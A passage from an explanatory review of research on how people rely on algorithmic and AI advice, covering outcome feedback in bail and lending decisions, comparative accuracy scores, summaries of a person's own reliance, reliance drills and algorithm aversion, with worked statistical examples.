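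One finding comes close to a test of feedback. After judges handled the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge, their release rate in unrelated cases was 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. Most of the change came from detaining people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The misconduct rate among those they released hardly changed (down 0.1 points, standard error 2.5), so there is no sign that they became better at choosing whom to detain.

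Public pressure also made judges harsher for a short time, though here they followed the algorithm more often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges up for re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They soon went back to following it as often as before, and misconduct rates changed little throughout.

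Poor overrides also occur outside courts. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. But Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

### Acting on some cases at random

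Learning what would have happened in an individual case requires acting on it. Suppose a loan officer turned down 400 applicants the AI had recommended, and her bank lends to 40 of them chosen by lottery. If 30 repay, about 75% of the 400 would probably have repaid, though with 40 loans the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 86%. This estimate assumes only that the bank sticks to the lottery. The officer also finds out whether each of the 40 applicants she rejected repaid, which she can't learn from comparisons between judges.

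This costs the bank ten defaults. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) works out how a decision maker should balance such costs against the later benefit of knowing more. In the version on IBM Research's slides (2021), a success earns 1 − c, a failure costs c, and a rejection earns nothing. If c is 0.8, a loan is worth making for its own expected return only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. But when the bank knows little about a group of applicants, it should accept a somewhat lower chance, because if the group turns out to be reliable, the bank can profit from lending to it for years. Wei shows that the threshold should become stricter as results come in, which favours testing early, before a few bad results have put people off.

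Wei's aim is to make good decisions over time, so a bank that wants to give its officers feedback would have to make some extra loans just to learn their outcomes. Whether such tests are acceptable depends on how they affect the people involved. A lottery that gives a rejected applicant a loan is easier to defend than one that gives a biopsy to a patient whose doctor thinks she is healthy.

### Following up the rest

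Some outcomes hidden by overrides still occur and may be recorded elsewhere. A tumour keeps growing whether or not a doctor orders a biopsy, so a cancer registry may eventually list the patient she sent home. A rejected borrower may get a loan elsewhere, perhaps on different terms, and the other bank's records would show whether he repaid it. A hospital or bank that linked these records to its staff's overrides could tell them how those cases turned out without taking new risks. The results would arrive late and miss people who moved away. Linked records can't show a bail judge whether a detained defendant would have missed his court date, because he never had the chance to miss it.

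It is quicker to have another doctor look at the same scan and say whether she agrees with the override, but this gives only her opinion, not the patient's actual condition. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) add in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that review panels are expensive because qualified people are scarce and the data are often sensitive.

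### Borrowing labels where experts agree

De-Arteaga and her co-authors propose an easier substitute in the 2018 paper. They train a model to predict what experts would decide. When the predicted chance that experts would act is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they treat the experts' decision as the outcome. For example, if nearly every call worker at a child-protection hotline would dismiss a certain kind of call, the researchers record such calls as harmless.

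They tested this on the first hotline report about each of 47,305 children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there learn whether a child later had to leave home only if they investigate the report. On the real data, the borrowed labels made no overall difference, probably because there were few calls that workers almost always dismissed. In a partly artificial version of the data, where the confident dismissals were always correct, a model without borrowed labels did poorly on those calls, and adding the labels helped. This shows that the method works when experts who agree are right, but it doesn't test how often they are.

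Agreement is also hard to measure because most organisations record only one expert's decision per case. The 2021 paper estimates it by checking whether a prediction of the experts' decision depends on the past decisions of many experts or only a few. De-Arteaga and her co-authors acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the records alone can't rule this out.

This assumption is a serious problem for feedback on overrides. If all the doctors in a hospital dismiss an AI's warnings about young patients and leave those patients untested, the borrowed labels will record them as healthy, and every doctor will be told that she was right to dismiss the warnings.

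### Telling the decision makers

Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges might benefit from regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, to learn which facts outside the algorithm matter. They did not test this, and they do not report showing any judge an estimate of how good her overrides were. Their study did the most to recover hidden outcomes, but it did not measure how recovered outcomes affect judges' reliance on the algorithm.

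The feedback they suggest could do harm. A judge who hears only about failures doesn't learn how many people with the same characteristics stayed out of trouble after release, or what the people she detained would have done. The arrests for violent crimes were vivid failures of this kind, and judges responded by rejecting more of the algorithm's recommendations to release.

A better message would compare the two kinds of override: "About 10 of the 100 people you detained against the algorithm's advice would have committed misconduct, and 25 of the 100 you released against it did." But the average judge in the study had only about 610 cases in three and a half years, and detained someone against the algorithm's advice in roughly 60 of them. Angelova and colleagues consider their estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to show how well each one did. A court could instead report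 the average for all its judges, but that would give the few whose overrides improve on the algorithm a reason to stop overriding it.

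## Does it help to show people how accurate they are compared with the AI?

When the right answers are available, a system can show each user their own accuracy beside the AI's. A court doesn't have all the right answers, so it can only estimate how its judges compare with their algorithm.

Whether people should follow the AI depends on their own accuracy and the AI's, and they tend to misjudge both. Even after seeing outcomes, Green and Chen's participants and Wiczorek and Meyer's students had a poor idea of how accurate they were compared with the AI.

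### What two totals can teach

Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and its user 65%, and their errors are unrelated. In 400 two-option cases, both are right in 221 and both are wrong in 21. They disagree in the other 158, where the AI is right 119 times and the user 39 times. Suppose also that the user feels sure in 100 of the 400 cases and is right in 95 of those, but in only 165 of the other 300. The table shows three ways of handling the disagreements.

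| In disagreements, the user | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer half the time, at random | 60 of 119 | 20 of 39 | 300 (75%) |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 119 of 119 | 39 of 39 | 340 (85%) |
| Keeps their own answer only when sure | 115 of 119 | 25 of 39 | 350 (87.5%) |

A user who accepts half of the AI's advice and then learns that the AI is 85% accurate and they are 65% accurate has good reason to follow the AI every time. This is the best rule the two scores support, and it raises the user's accuracy by ten points. But the user then accepts all 60 of the AI's errors, including 39 on cases they had got right. They now have no reason to try to recognise wrong advice, though they were no better at it before seeing the scores.

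To reach the 350 correct decisions, users need a more detailed comparison than a running score, which averages together the cases where they feel sure and the cases where they don't. When they feel sure, they are right 95% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. Otherwise they are right 55% of the time.

### Scores and the willingness to follow

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) reported an early test of showing people this comparison, from before chatbots were common, in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,994 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to predict the outcome of each of 40 speed dates, before and after seeing a model's yes-or-no prediction. Some workers read at the start that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. After 20 dates, a screen showed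 everyone their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before people saw the screen showing their own score and the model's, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it. Afterwards, it explained 1.4%. People in every group agreed with the model more often in the second half, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score only 80%. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's score with their own, since only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model. However, everyone saw the screen, so practice might also explain the increase in agreement.

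Their third experiment gives better evidence. The model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates, depending on the group, and then made the same predictions for everyone. Its accuracy on those first dates significantly affected how often people followed it afterwards, whatever accuracy they had read about at the start. The researchers measured how often people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it, but not whether they followed it in the right cases.

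### The AI's earnings beside the user's own

In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), participants managed a simulated bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order, without knowing how demand varied. They ordered alone for five days. For the next 30 days, they chose an order, saw an algorithm's recommendation and could adopt it. One group also saw the algorithm's cumulative earnings next to their own.

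If people respond to comparative scores, they should have done so in this study. The algorithm's recommendations soon came close to the best possible order, and only 52 of 609 participants earned more than it did. Following its recommendations every day would have raised the average participant's profit by about 10%, and by 27% when demand varied widely.

At the end, people who had seen the earnings, which showed that the algorithm was earning more, rated their trust in it at 4.84 out of 7, compared with 4.09 for people who had the same algorithm but only general information about it. But they adopted 48.2% of its recommendations, compared with 45.2% in the other group, a difference that was not significant (p = .44).

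People who saw the earnings increased their use of the advice by about half a percentage point per day relative to the comparison group. Two groups that received explanations instead of earnings showed almost the same trend, so the increase may have little to do with seeing the earnings.

Altintas and colleagues don't report whether people who saw the display earned more than those who didn't, but the algorithm earned significantly more than every group, including the one with the display. The display's effect on trust is also uncertain, because the researchers recruited most of the display group in September 2022, four months after the other participants, and the two sets of people may have differed in other ways.

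A more recent experiment also suggests that people can gain a lot from an AI while remaining poor at catching its errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did not test showing people scores. Accuracy rose from 24.6% without an AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with one. When the AI was wrong, people recovered from its error only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on what they saw besides its answer. Recovery was highest when they saw the AI's predicted probabilities, but the differences between conditions fell just short of significance (p = .055).

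### Showing people their own mistakes

Some people may ignore an AI because they overestimate themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether correcting the overestimate helps. They focused on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overrate how well they do it.

In one study, 249 participants answered logic questions with four options, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four of every six. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help. In this first batch, the 101 people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% among people who estimated correctly. They also got fewer questions right, 45% compared with 61%. Part of that difference in accuracy comes from how the researchers formed the groups, because someone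 who expects four right answers but has bad luck will score low and be counted as overestimating.

All participants then answered four more questions. For half of them, these questions served as a tutorial that showed the right answer and, if they had chosen wrongly, explained why their choice was wrong. A final batch of six questions followed. (The experiment also tested highlighted text as an explanation of the AI's advice, which made no significant difference.)

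The tutorial seemed to help people estimate their own scores more accurately. Among the 87 people who took it and had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions (p < .001). Some improvement was likely even without the tutorial, because the researchers had picked these people for having guessed wrong the first time. They also didn't compare them with similar people who had no tutorial.

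He and colleagues found no significant effect of the tutorial on appropriate reliance. On the final batch, people with and without the tutorial did not differ significantly on any of six measures of accuracy and reliance (threshold p = .0125). The measure closest to significance was relative AI reliance, the rate at which people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer (p = .031).

The tutorial seems to have helped some people and hurt others. Among people who had overestimated themselves, the share of disagreements with the AI that ended in a right answer rose from 27% to 41%. Among those who had underestimated themselves, overall accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers think these people may have come to feel superior to the AI, or may have lost faith in it after seeing it make a mistake.

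Chance could produce the same pattern. With only six questions, people who score 73% have often been lucky and people who score 46% have often been unlucky, so both groups should move towards the average of about 57% next time. To check this, one would need to see whether the same groups changed as much without the tutorial.

He and colleagues also report that changes in self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement in accuracy among people who had overestimated themselves. But they calculate self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so anyone who gets one more question right and keeps the same estimate will seem less overconfident. The two measures would therefore be related even if people had learned nothing about their own ability.

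The tutorial showed individual mistakes and left participants to work out how they compared with the AI, so it was not really a comparative score. It was also a poor sample of the AI's accuracy. According to the description of the design, the AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions but only a third of the others. (Only one tutorial mistake is mentioned in the discussion.) People who got three of the four right could reasonably conclude they were better than the AI.

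### Learning when to trust oneself

The user in the earlier example would gain most from knowing that they are right 95% of the time when they feel sure and 55% of the time when they don't. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to teach people how well their confidence matches their accuracy. They reasoned that people will reject correct advice when they are too sure of a wrong answer, and accept wrong advice when they doubt a correct one.

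Participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and said how confident they were. In a first study with 94 people, those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly rejected more correct advice and accepted more wrong advice (correlations of 0.40 and 0.34).

A second study, without an AI, compared three ways of improving the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, using 241 participants. One group had to consider why they might be wrong, and another bet coins on their answers. A third group practised on 20 profiles, learning after each one the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. They then saw a summary of their accuracy at each level of confidence. Considering why they might be wrong and getting feedback both improved the match, but people found the first more tiring. People who got no help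 were the worst calibrated, but they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than those two groups did.

The third study tested the feedback with an AI that displayed its confidence. Of the 117 participants, 57 had the feedback session beforehand. They rejected correct advice less often than the others and made better decisions, but they did not accept wrong advice any less often.

Ma and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two groups agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. The feedback seems instead to have changed which advice people took. When they and the AI disagreed, people with feedback more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. This suggests they were better at telling when to follow the AI, which is plausible because confidence, unlike a total score, varies from case to case.

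The effect on how people respond to wrong advice is also hard to measure. If the third study used the same mix of profiles as the first, each person saw only five wrong recommendations.

But the feedback may have helped simply by making people better at guessing incomes, since the feedback group practised on 20 profiles with answers while the others saw only a few demonstrations. In the second study, the feedback group did become more accurate when working without AI. The people who considered the opposite or placed bets also became more accurate, even though they saw no answers, which suggests that part of the benefit came from thinking more carefully.

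Asking people to make the comparison themselves seems to help less. In one condition of *Engaging with AI* (2025), users had to state their own confidence and estimate the AI's before deciding. Their trust fell slightly, but their view of the system's reliability did not change significantly. The paper suggests they may have struggled to judge the AI's confidence or compare it with their own.

### When the score misleads

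Over a few cases, the less accurate of the user and the AI can get the higher score. The table shows the chance that a user will score at least as high as an AI that is right 85% of the time, if their errors are unrelated.

| Cases in the score | User right 65% of the time | User right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 62% |
| 20 | 9% | 42% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 20% |

After a four-case tutorial, two in five of the weaker users would see no reason to follow an AI that is 20 points more accurate than they are. Users who are nearly as accurate as the AI will often get the wrong impression even after 100 cases, but that matters less because ignoring the AI lowers their accuracy by only five points.

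People can give more weight to a model's results on a small sample than to its stated accuracy on a large data set. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) ran a follow-up to the speed-dating experiments with 1,224 people. After 20 predictions, participants saw that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them. For the next 20 dates, all of the models made the same predictions and were right 80% of the time. People who had seen the higher score switched to the model's answer more often, by 0.75 standard deviations. Whether the researchers had said at the start that the model was 60% or 90% accurate on a large data set made a difference of only 0.19 standard deviations.

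Both scores were misleading about later accuracy. People were right on 63% of the later dates on their own, so those who had seen the model score 55% were giving up useful advice. An AI that is right 80% of the time would score 55% or lower on 20 cases only about 1% of the time, so the experiment exaggerates how far a score is likely to be off, but it does show how much weight people give to 20 cases.

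After people had seen the score, whether the model generally expressed high or low confidence also had no detectable effect on how often they followed it. Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people who go by the observed score alone will ignore confidence even when it is a good guide to which predictions are right.

Overall accuracy scores can mislead people when the AI is weak on one type of case, even if the sample is large. Suppose the loan officer's AI is always right about typed applications but wrong about half of the handwritten ones, which make up 4% of the total. If she is right 90% of the time on both, their overall scores will settle at about 98% for the AI and 90% for her. If she relied on those scores, she would follow the AI on handwritten applications too, even though she is more accurate on them. Separate scores for each type would show this, but she would need about 500 applications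 to get even 20 handwritten ones, and with so few cases the scores could still be off by chance.

The score's accuracy also depends on the outcomes used to calculate it, which may be late or censored. The doctor who learned only from her own biopsies would have scored higher than the AI at recognising ill patients, even though the AI was better. Ma and colleagues' feedback session avoids both problems by using past cases with known answers, as long as those cases resemble the ones people will face later.

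## Does a summary of a person's own reliance change how they rely?

Comparative scores show people how accurate they and the AI are, but not what they did with the AI's advice. Reliance feedback can summarize either their mistakes or their use of the AI. A summary of mistakes, such as "you followed 4 of 10 wrong recommendations", requires someone to know which recommendations were wrong. A summary of use, such as "the assistant did most of this problem", needs only a record of what the person did, so it works even when outcomes are late, censored or nonexistent. But it can't show alone whether someone relied too much or too little. Almost all of the evidence is about summaries of use.

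### Notes on how learners used an assistant

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026) ran a preregistered experiment in August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK who practised fraction arithmetic. They randomly assigned participants to five groups, four of which could ask a chatbot for help. The chatbot gave hints by default and the full answer only if explicitly asked. One of these four groups had only the chatbot, a second also received notes about how they were using it, a third earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for, and the fourth had both the notes and the points reduction.

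Everyone saw the correct solution after each of the ten practice problems. People in the notes groups then read a few sentences that a language model had written from the record of their session. These covered how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and one thing to notice about their understanding. A bar showed where the problem fell on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The notes did not give instructions, praise people or comment on whether their answers were right.

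The researchers measured how often people asked for the full answer on the last nine practice problems. They left out the first because nobody had seen a note yet. Everyone then solved six new problems without the chatbot.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 146 | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
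| Chatbot and notes | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, notes and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Across the four chatbot groups, the notes reduced requests for full answers by 5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.0), or less than half a problem out of nine. They raised test scores by 5.3 points (−0.1 to 10.7), or about a third of a problem out of six. The main analysis compared odds and found both effects significant in one-sided tests (p = .026 and .030). Two-sided p-values would have been just above .05 for both.

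These averages understate the change among the minority who asked the chatbot for full answers. About 60% of people who had only the chatbot never asked for one, so the notes had nothing to reduce for people like them. The notes hardly changed how many people asked at least once (38%, against 39% with the chatbot only). Among those who did ask, people with notes asked on roughly 34% of problems, compared with roughly 46% for people without notes, a difference of about one problem. After asking for the full answer to one problem, people with notes asked again on the next 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without notes.

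The points, by contrast, made people use the chatbot less for help of any kind, but had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test scores.

The drop in requests for answers probably explains only part of the improvement in test scores. People whose rate of asking for the full answer was 10 percentage points higher had 32% lower odds of getting each test problem right. Even if asking caused all of that difference, a five-point drop in requests would account for only about half of the notes' effect on the test. The notes may also have made people pay more attention to the method, or chance may have made the effect look larger than it was. The notes did not make people detectably better at predicting their own test scores.

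Nobody knows whether the effect lasted after the notes stopped. People took the test straight after practice, without the chatbot, so it measured their skill with fractions, not whether they would keep asking for fewer answers. Maier and colleagues did no follow-up and say longer studies are needed.

They also worried that participants might take the notes as a request to use the chatbot less and comply out of politeness. They therefore banned instructions from the notes but allowed pointed facts, such as that the assistant had produced the working and the learner had only read it. Many readers would take that as a hint. All participants also knew that a test without AI was coming, which made it clear what good use of the chatbot would look like.

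The experiment did not test whether notes help people tell right advice from wrong. The researchers gave the chatbot a verified solution to every problem, so people who asked for the answer were not overrelying in the sense of following wrong advice.

### Seeing months of use at once

Many questions that people ask chatbots have no right answer, such as whether to quit a job, so a summary can only describe how a person uses the chatbot. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 Americans uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, 140,834 messages in all. A language model sorted their personal questions by whether they asked the AI to judge or decide ("What should my fitness goals be?") or to help the person think ("What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?"). Participants then saw charts of their own habits.

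Before seeing the charts, only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role in which they used AI most. People tended to underestimate how often they asked it to judge or decide for them. Afterwards, 35 expressed surprise, and 19 said they would rely on AI less in this way. But 7 wanted to use AI more, 6 planned no change, and 25 thought they were already using it about the right amount.

People stated these intentions straight after seeing the charts, and there is no evidence here that anyone acted on them. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified finished the study, so the participants may have been unusually curious about their habits. Nearly all of them (51) accepted the charts as accurate, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they had just judged their own use so badly. In a check on 219 messages, the language model and the human experts chose the same one of nine categories a little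 over 70% of the time, so the charts' percentages were approximate.

Greater awareness may not change how people behave. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged replies for problems such as overconfidence or flattery. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in their behaviour. The flags described the chatbot's replies, not the user's habits, so this is only indirect evidence about summaries of a person's own reliance. Asking people to reflect on their trust may not do much either. In a check by Srinivasan and Thomason, people who had to rate their trust in the AI overrelied on it 34.8% of the time, compared with 37.2% of the time for those who didn't.

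### A display that led one student to rely more

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built a text editor that shows writers how similar their draft is to AI text they have consulted. Writers paste in the AI's suggestions, and bars beside the draft rise and fall as they type. Four university students used it to write three paragraphs on a topic of their choice, thinking aloud as they worked.

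One student tried to push the bars down. Another valued being made aware that a bar had jumped after they pasted in some AI text. A third was reassured that the bar for structure was lower than expected. The remaining student, Participant 2, saw room to rely on the AI more, which people might not expect from such a tool: "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel."

That is a reasonable way to read a display with no target. Participant 2 may have had a limit in mind, seen that the draft was well below it, and concluded that there was room for more. The people practising fractions knew which way to change because they had a test ahead of them, whereas a writer looking at a bar has to set their own standard.

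A study of four students can show that a reaction is possible but not how common it is. If one of the four reacts this way, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The study had no comparison group, and thinking aloud in front of a researcher may have made the students more careful than usual. Welzel and Vincent call their analysis illustrative. They didn't measure whether the display improved anyone's writing, and they distinguish adopting AI text from overreliance, so they can't say whether Participant 2 would have been wrong to use more AI text.

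Their larger experiment shows why a raw similarity score is hard to interpret. The 47 participants wrote two pieces about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. People who had seen the suggestion scored 0.68 for similarity in meaning to it, on a measure with a maximum of 1. People who had never seen it scored 0.64, because they were writing about the same story. A writer shown a score of 0.64 might think they had taken most of their ideas from the AI when they had taken none. A display of this score would also need to show how similar the text would have been without the suggestion.

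### Summaries of mistakes have hardly been tested

No experiment seems to have told some people how much wrong AI advice they had followed and how much right advice they had rejected, then compared their later decisions with those of people who weren't told. This is surprising, because researchers routinely calculate these rates for their own analyses. Among the 22 experiments in their review, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which some intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which one made it worse and six with no clear effect. So there is little reason to assume that a summary would work just because it is accurate.

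A few experiments come close to testing this. Bahner and colleagues' students heard after each training unit how many faults they had detected, but the students had also just seen the aid miss faults, and either experience could have made them more watchful. Ma and colleagues gave people feedback on their confidence in their own judgement, before they had received any AI advice. He and colleagues' tutorial explained people's wrong answers but did not count how often they had misused the advice.

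### What one person's count can show

Even an accurate count may give little information about one person's reliance. Suppose a user has followed 4 of 10 wrong recommendations. If she is equally likely to follow any wrong recommendation, the 95% interval for that probability is about 17% to 69%. She might catch most errors or miss two thirds of them.

| Wrong recommendations followed | Plausible range for the true rate | Decisions needed if the AI is wrong 20% of the time | Decisions needed if it is wrong 2% of the time |
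|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 17–69% | 50 | 500 |
| 8 of 20 | 22–61% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 40 of 100 | 31–50% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 160 of 400 | 35–45% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

She needs even more decisions if the summary counts only the wrong recommendations for which her own first answer was right. If she is right 65% of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, only 65 of every 100 wrong recommendations qualify. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, she needs about 770 decisions to collect 100 such cases. At ten decisions a day, that takes 77 working days, by which time she may have changed her habits or the company may have replaced the AI.

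Small counts can also make users look different when they aren't, as may have happened with He and colleagues' groups. Suppose 100 users would all follow wrong advice 40% of the time. After ten wrong recommendations each, about 17 of them will have followed six or more, and about 17 will have followed two or fewer. In the next block of ten, both groups will follow about four on average. A warning given to the first group would then seem to have worked even if it had no effect, so an experiment on such summaries needs a randomly chosen group that gets no summary.

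One remedy is to combine each person's count with the average for similar users, as the loan officer combined new outcomes with her earlier belief. Suppose users follow 25% of wrong advice on average, and the system gives this average the weight of 20 cases. Someone who followed wrong advice in 4 of 10 cases then gets an estimate of (5 + 4) ÷ 30 = 30%, instead of 40%. This makes false alarms less likely, but the system takes longer to identify someone who really is unusual.

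### What would make a summary useful to one person

A summary with enough cases can still mislead if it doesn't say what a good result would be. In the previous section, the user who kept their own answer only when sure did best, with 350 correct decisions out of 400. That user still gave up a correct first answer for a wrong recommendation in 25 of 39 cases. "You followed 64% of the wrong recommendations you could have corrected" would sound like a serious fault, even though the user had no better guide than their own confidence. If they responded by rejecting a random half of the AI's answers when unsure, their accuracy would fall from 87.5% to about 76%.

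The summary should therefore compare the user's results with what someone with the same information could have achieved. It should also sort the disagreements by something the user can see when deciding. For this user, it could read, "When you were unsure and disagreed with the AI, it was right 115 times out of 140. When you were sure, you were right 14 times out of 18." This covers both right and wrong advice, and it suggests what to do next time.

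But even this takes 400 decisions with known answers. The 14 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate between about 55% and 91%. The low end is barely above 50%, so the advice to trust oneself when sure has only weak support. Each count would be even smaller if the AI were rarely wrong, or if there were more categories than "sure" and "unsure".

*Reliance drills*, which test how people respond to AI advice that is worse or better than their own judgement, could supply the cases faster. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) focuses on overreliance but suggests that drills could also test for underreliance. If half of the recommendations in a drill were wrong, the user who is right 65% of the time would need about 310 cases instead of 770 to collect 100 wrong recommendations that they could have corrected. The drill's designers know the answers, so no outcomes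 are late or hidden.

The paper describes a single measure of both kinds of mistake as a goal. Such a measure might suit an organisation that monitors many people, but it would be a poor summary for an individual user, who needs to know which mistake to correct. A user who expects half of the advice in a drill to be wrong may also check it far more carefully than at work, and the summary would then describe only their behaviour in drills.

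## When does feedback make people reject good advice?

People who learn outcomes will see the AI make mistakes, and may then avoid it even though it does better than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. Sunstein and Gaffe's *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) also describes "softer" forms, in which people prefer human judgement without clear evidence about which does better. Outcome feedback could correct the softer forms by supplying that evidence, but it can also cause aversion to an AI that does better. Ahn and colleagues' participants gave a prediction less weight when the previous one had misled them, which could be a sensible lesson or the start of an aversion.

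### Betting on a forecaster after watching it

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran the experiments that gave the phenomenon its name. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer. They used data such as test scores and work experience to forecast how real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

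- One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true percentile after each.
- One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true percentile.
- One group made 15 forecasts and saw their own, the model's and the truth.
- The control group saw nothing.

Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The choice applied to all ten students, and each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

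Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing how their own forecasts performed did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

The result held in later experiments. Two, with 410 and 1,036 people, involved ranking American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's error was nearly twice the model's. In another, 354 people bet on either the model or a stranger's forecasts. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't seen it perform, though the difference was not significant in the smaller airline experiment (p = .11).

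Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The beliefs participants reported in the first experiment suggest that the effect is more complicated.

| What people had seen | Estimated share of the model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | Estimated share of their own | Confidence in the model (1–5) | Confidence in themselves (1–5) |
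|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 37% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Both | 37% | 32% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| True share (from average earnings) | 18% | 14% | – | – |

People who hadn't seen the model perform greatly overestimated it. Watching it brought their estimates closer to the truth, so feedback improved their trust calibration even though it made their reliance worse. People who saw the model's errors but not their own still overestimated themselves. On average they now thought they were the better forecasters, so it made sense for them to bet on themselves.

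Wrong beliefs don't fully explain why people reject the model. People who saw both forecasters still rated the model as more accurate on average, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. In the larger airline experiment, among people who expected the model to give more perfect answers than they would, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had (p = .027). People gave all these ratings after betting, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choice.

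The evidence for a double standard is also weaker than it first seems, because people started with more confidence in the model, so that confidence had further to fall. In the experiment with a stranger's forecasts, people who had watched only the model were 0.44 points less confident in it than the control group was. People who had watched only the stranger were 0.32 points less confident in the stranger. In the first experiment, where the human forecaster was the participant, the differences were 0.55 for the model and 0.23 for the participant. People may therefore be more lenient with themselves than with humans in general. But when all four groups in the stranger experiment are included, the gap is wider, at about 0.4 for the model and 0.2 for the stranger.

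### Why a steady forecaster can lose to an erratic one

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, so each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. This explanation isn't specific to machines. In an example from Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. People with this preference choose the forecaster with the best chance of a near-perfect answer, even if its average error is larger.

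Suppose a bakery needs a daily sales forecast. A model is off by 4 loaves every day. The manager is exactly right on half of the days and off by 10 on the others, so her average error is 5. Now suppose that people feel an error as its square root:

- model: √4 = 2
- manager: ½ × √0 + ½ × √10 ≈ 1.6

The manager's forecasts feel better, although they waste more bread. If sales were predictable enough for the model to be exactly right nine days in ten and off by 4 on the tenth, its score would be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the same person would choose the model.

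In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. People also preferred forecasters with more variable performance, all else being equal. In one experiment, they paid more for a model with a better chance of a perfect prediction than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) applies the same idea to people's own predictions. People tend to name the single most likely value, which gives them the best chance of being exactly right.

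If this is correct, a better AI won't solve the problem in fields where the future is uncertain for everyone. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti making this point about investing and medicine. Feedback would do the most damage in those fields, since it shows users how far the AI is from perfect. In the larger airline experiment, the model ranked 6 of the 50 states exactly right. People who hadn't seen it perform expected 30, and people who had expected about 15.

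However, the explanation doesn't fit that experiment very well. People in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to give a perfect answer, and Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that a desire for perfection couldn't be the main reason for the aversion. In the later studies, according to Chicago Booth, the important factor was people's belief that their own predictions were more likely to be perfect. So the explanation may hold only for people who believe this.

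### Do algorithms really get a special penalty?

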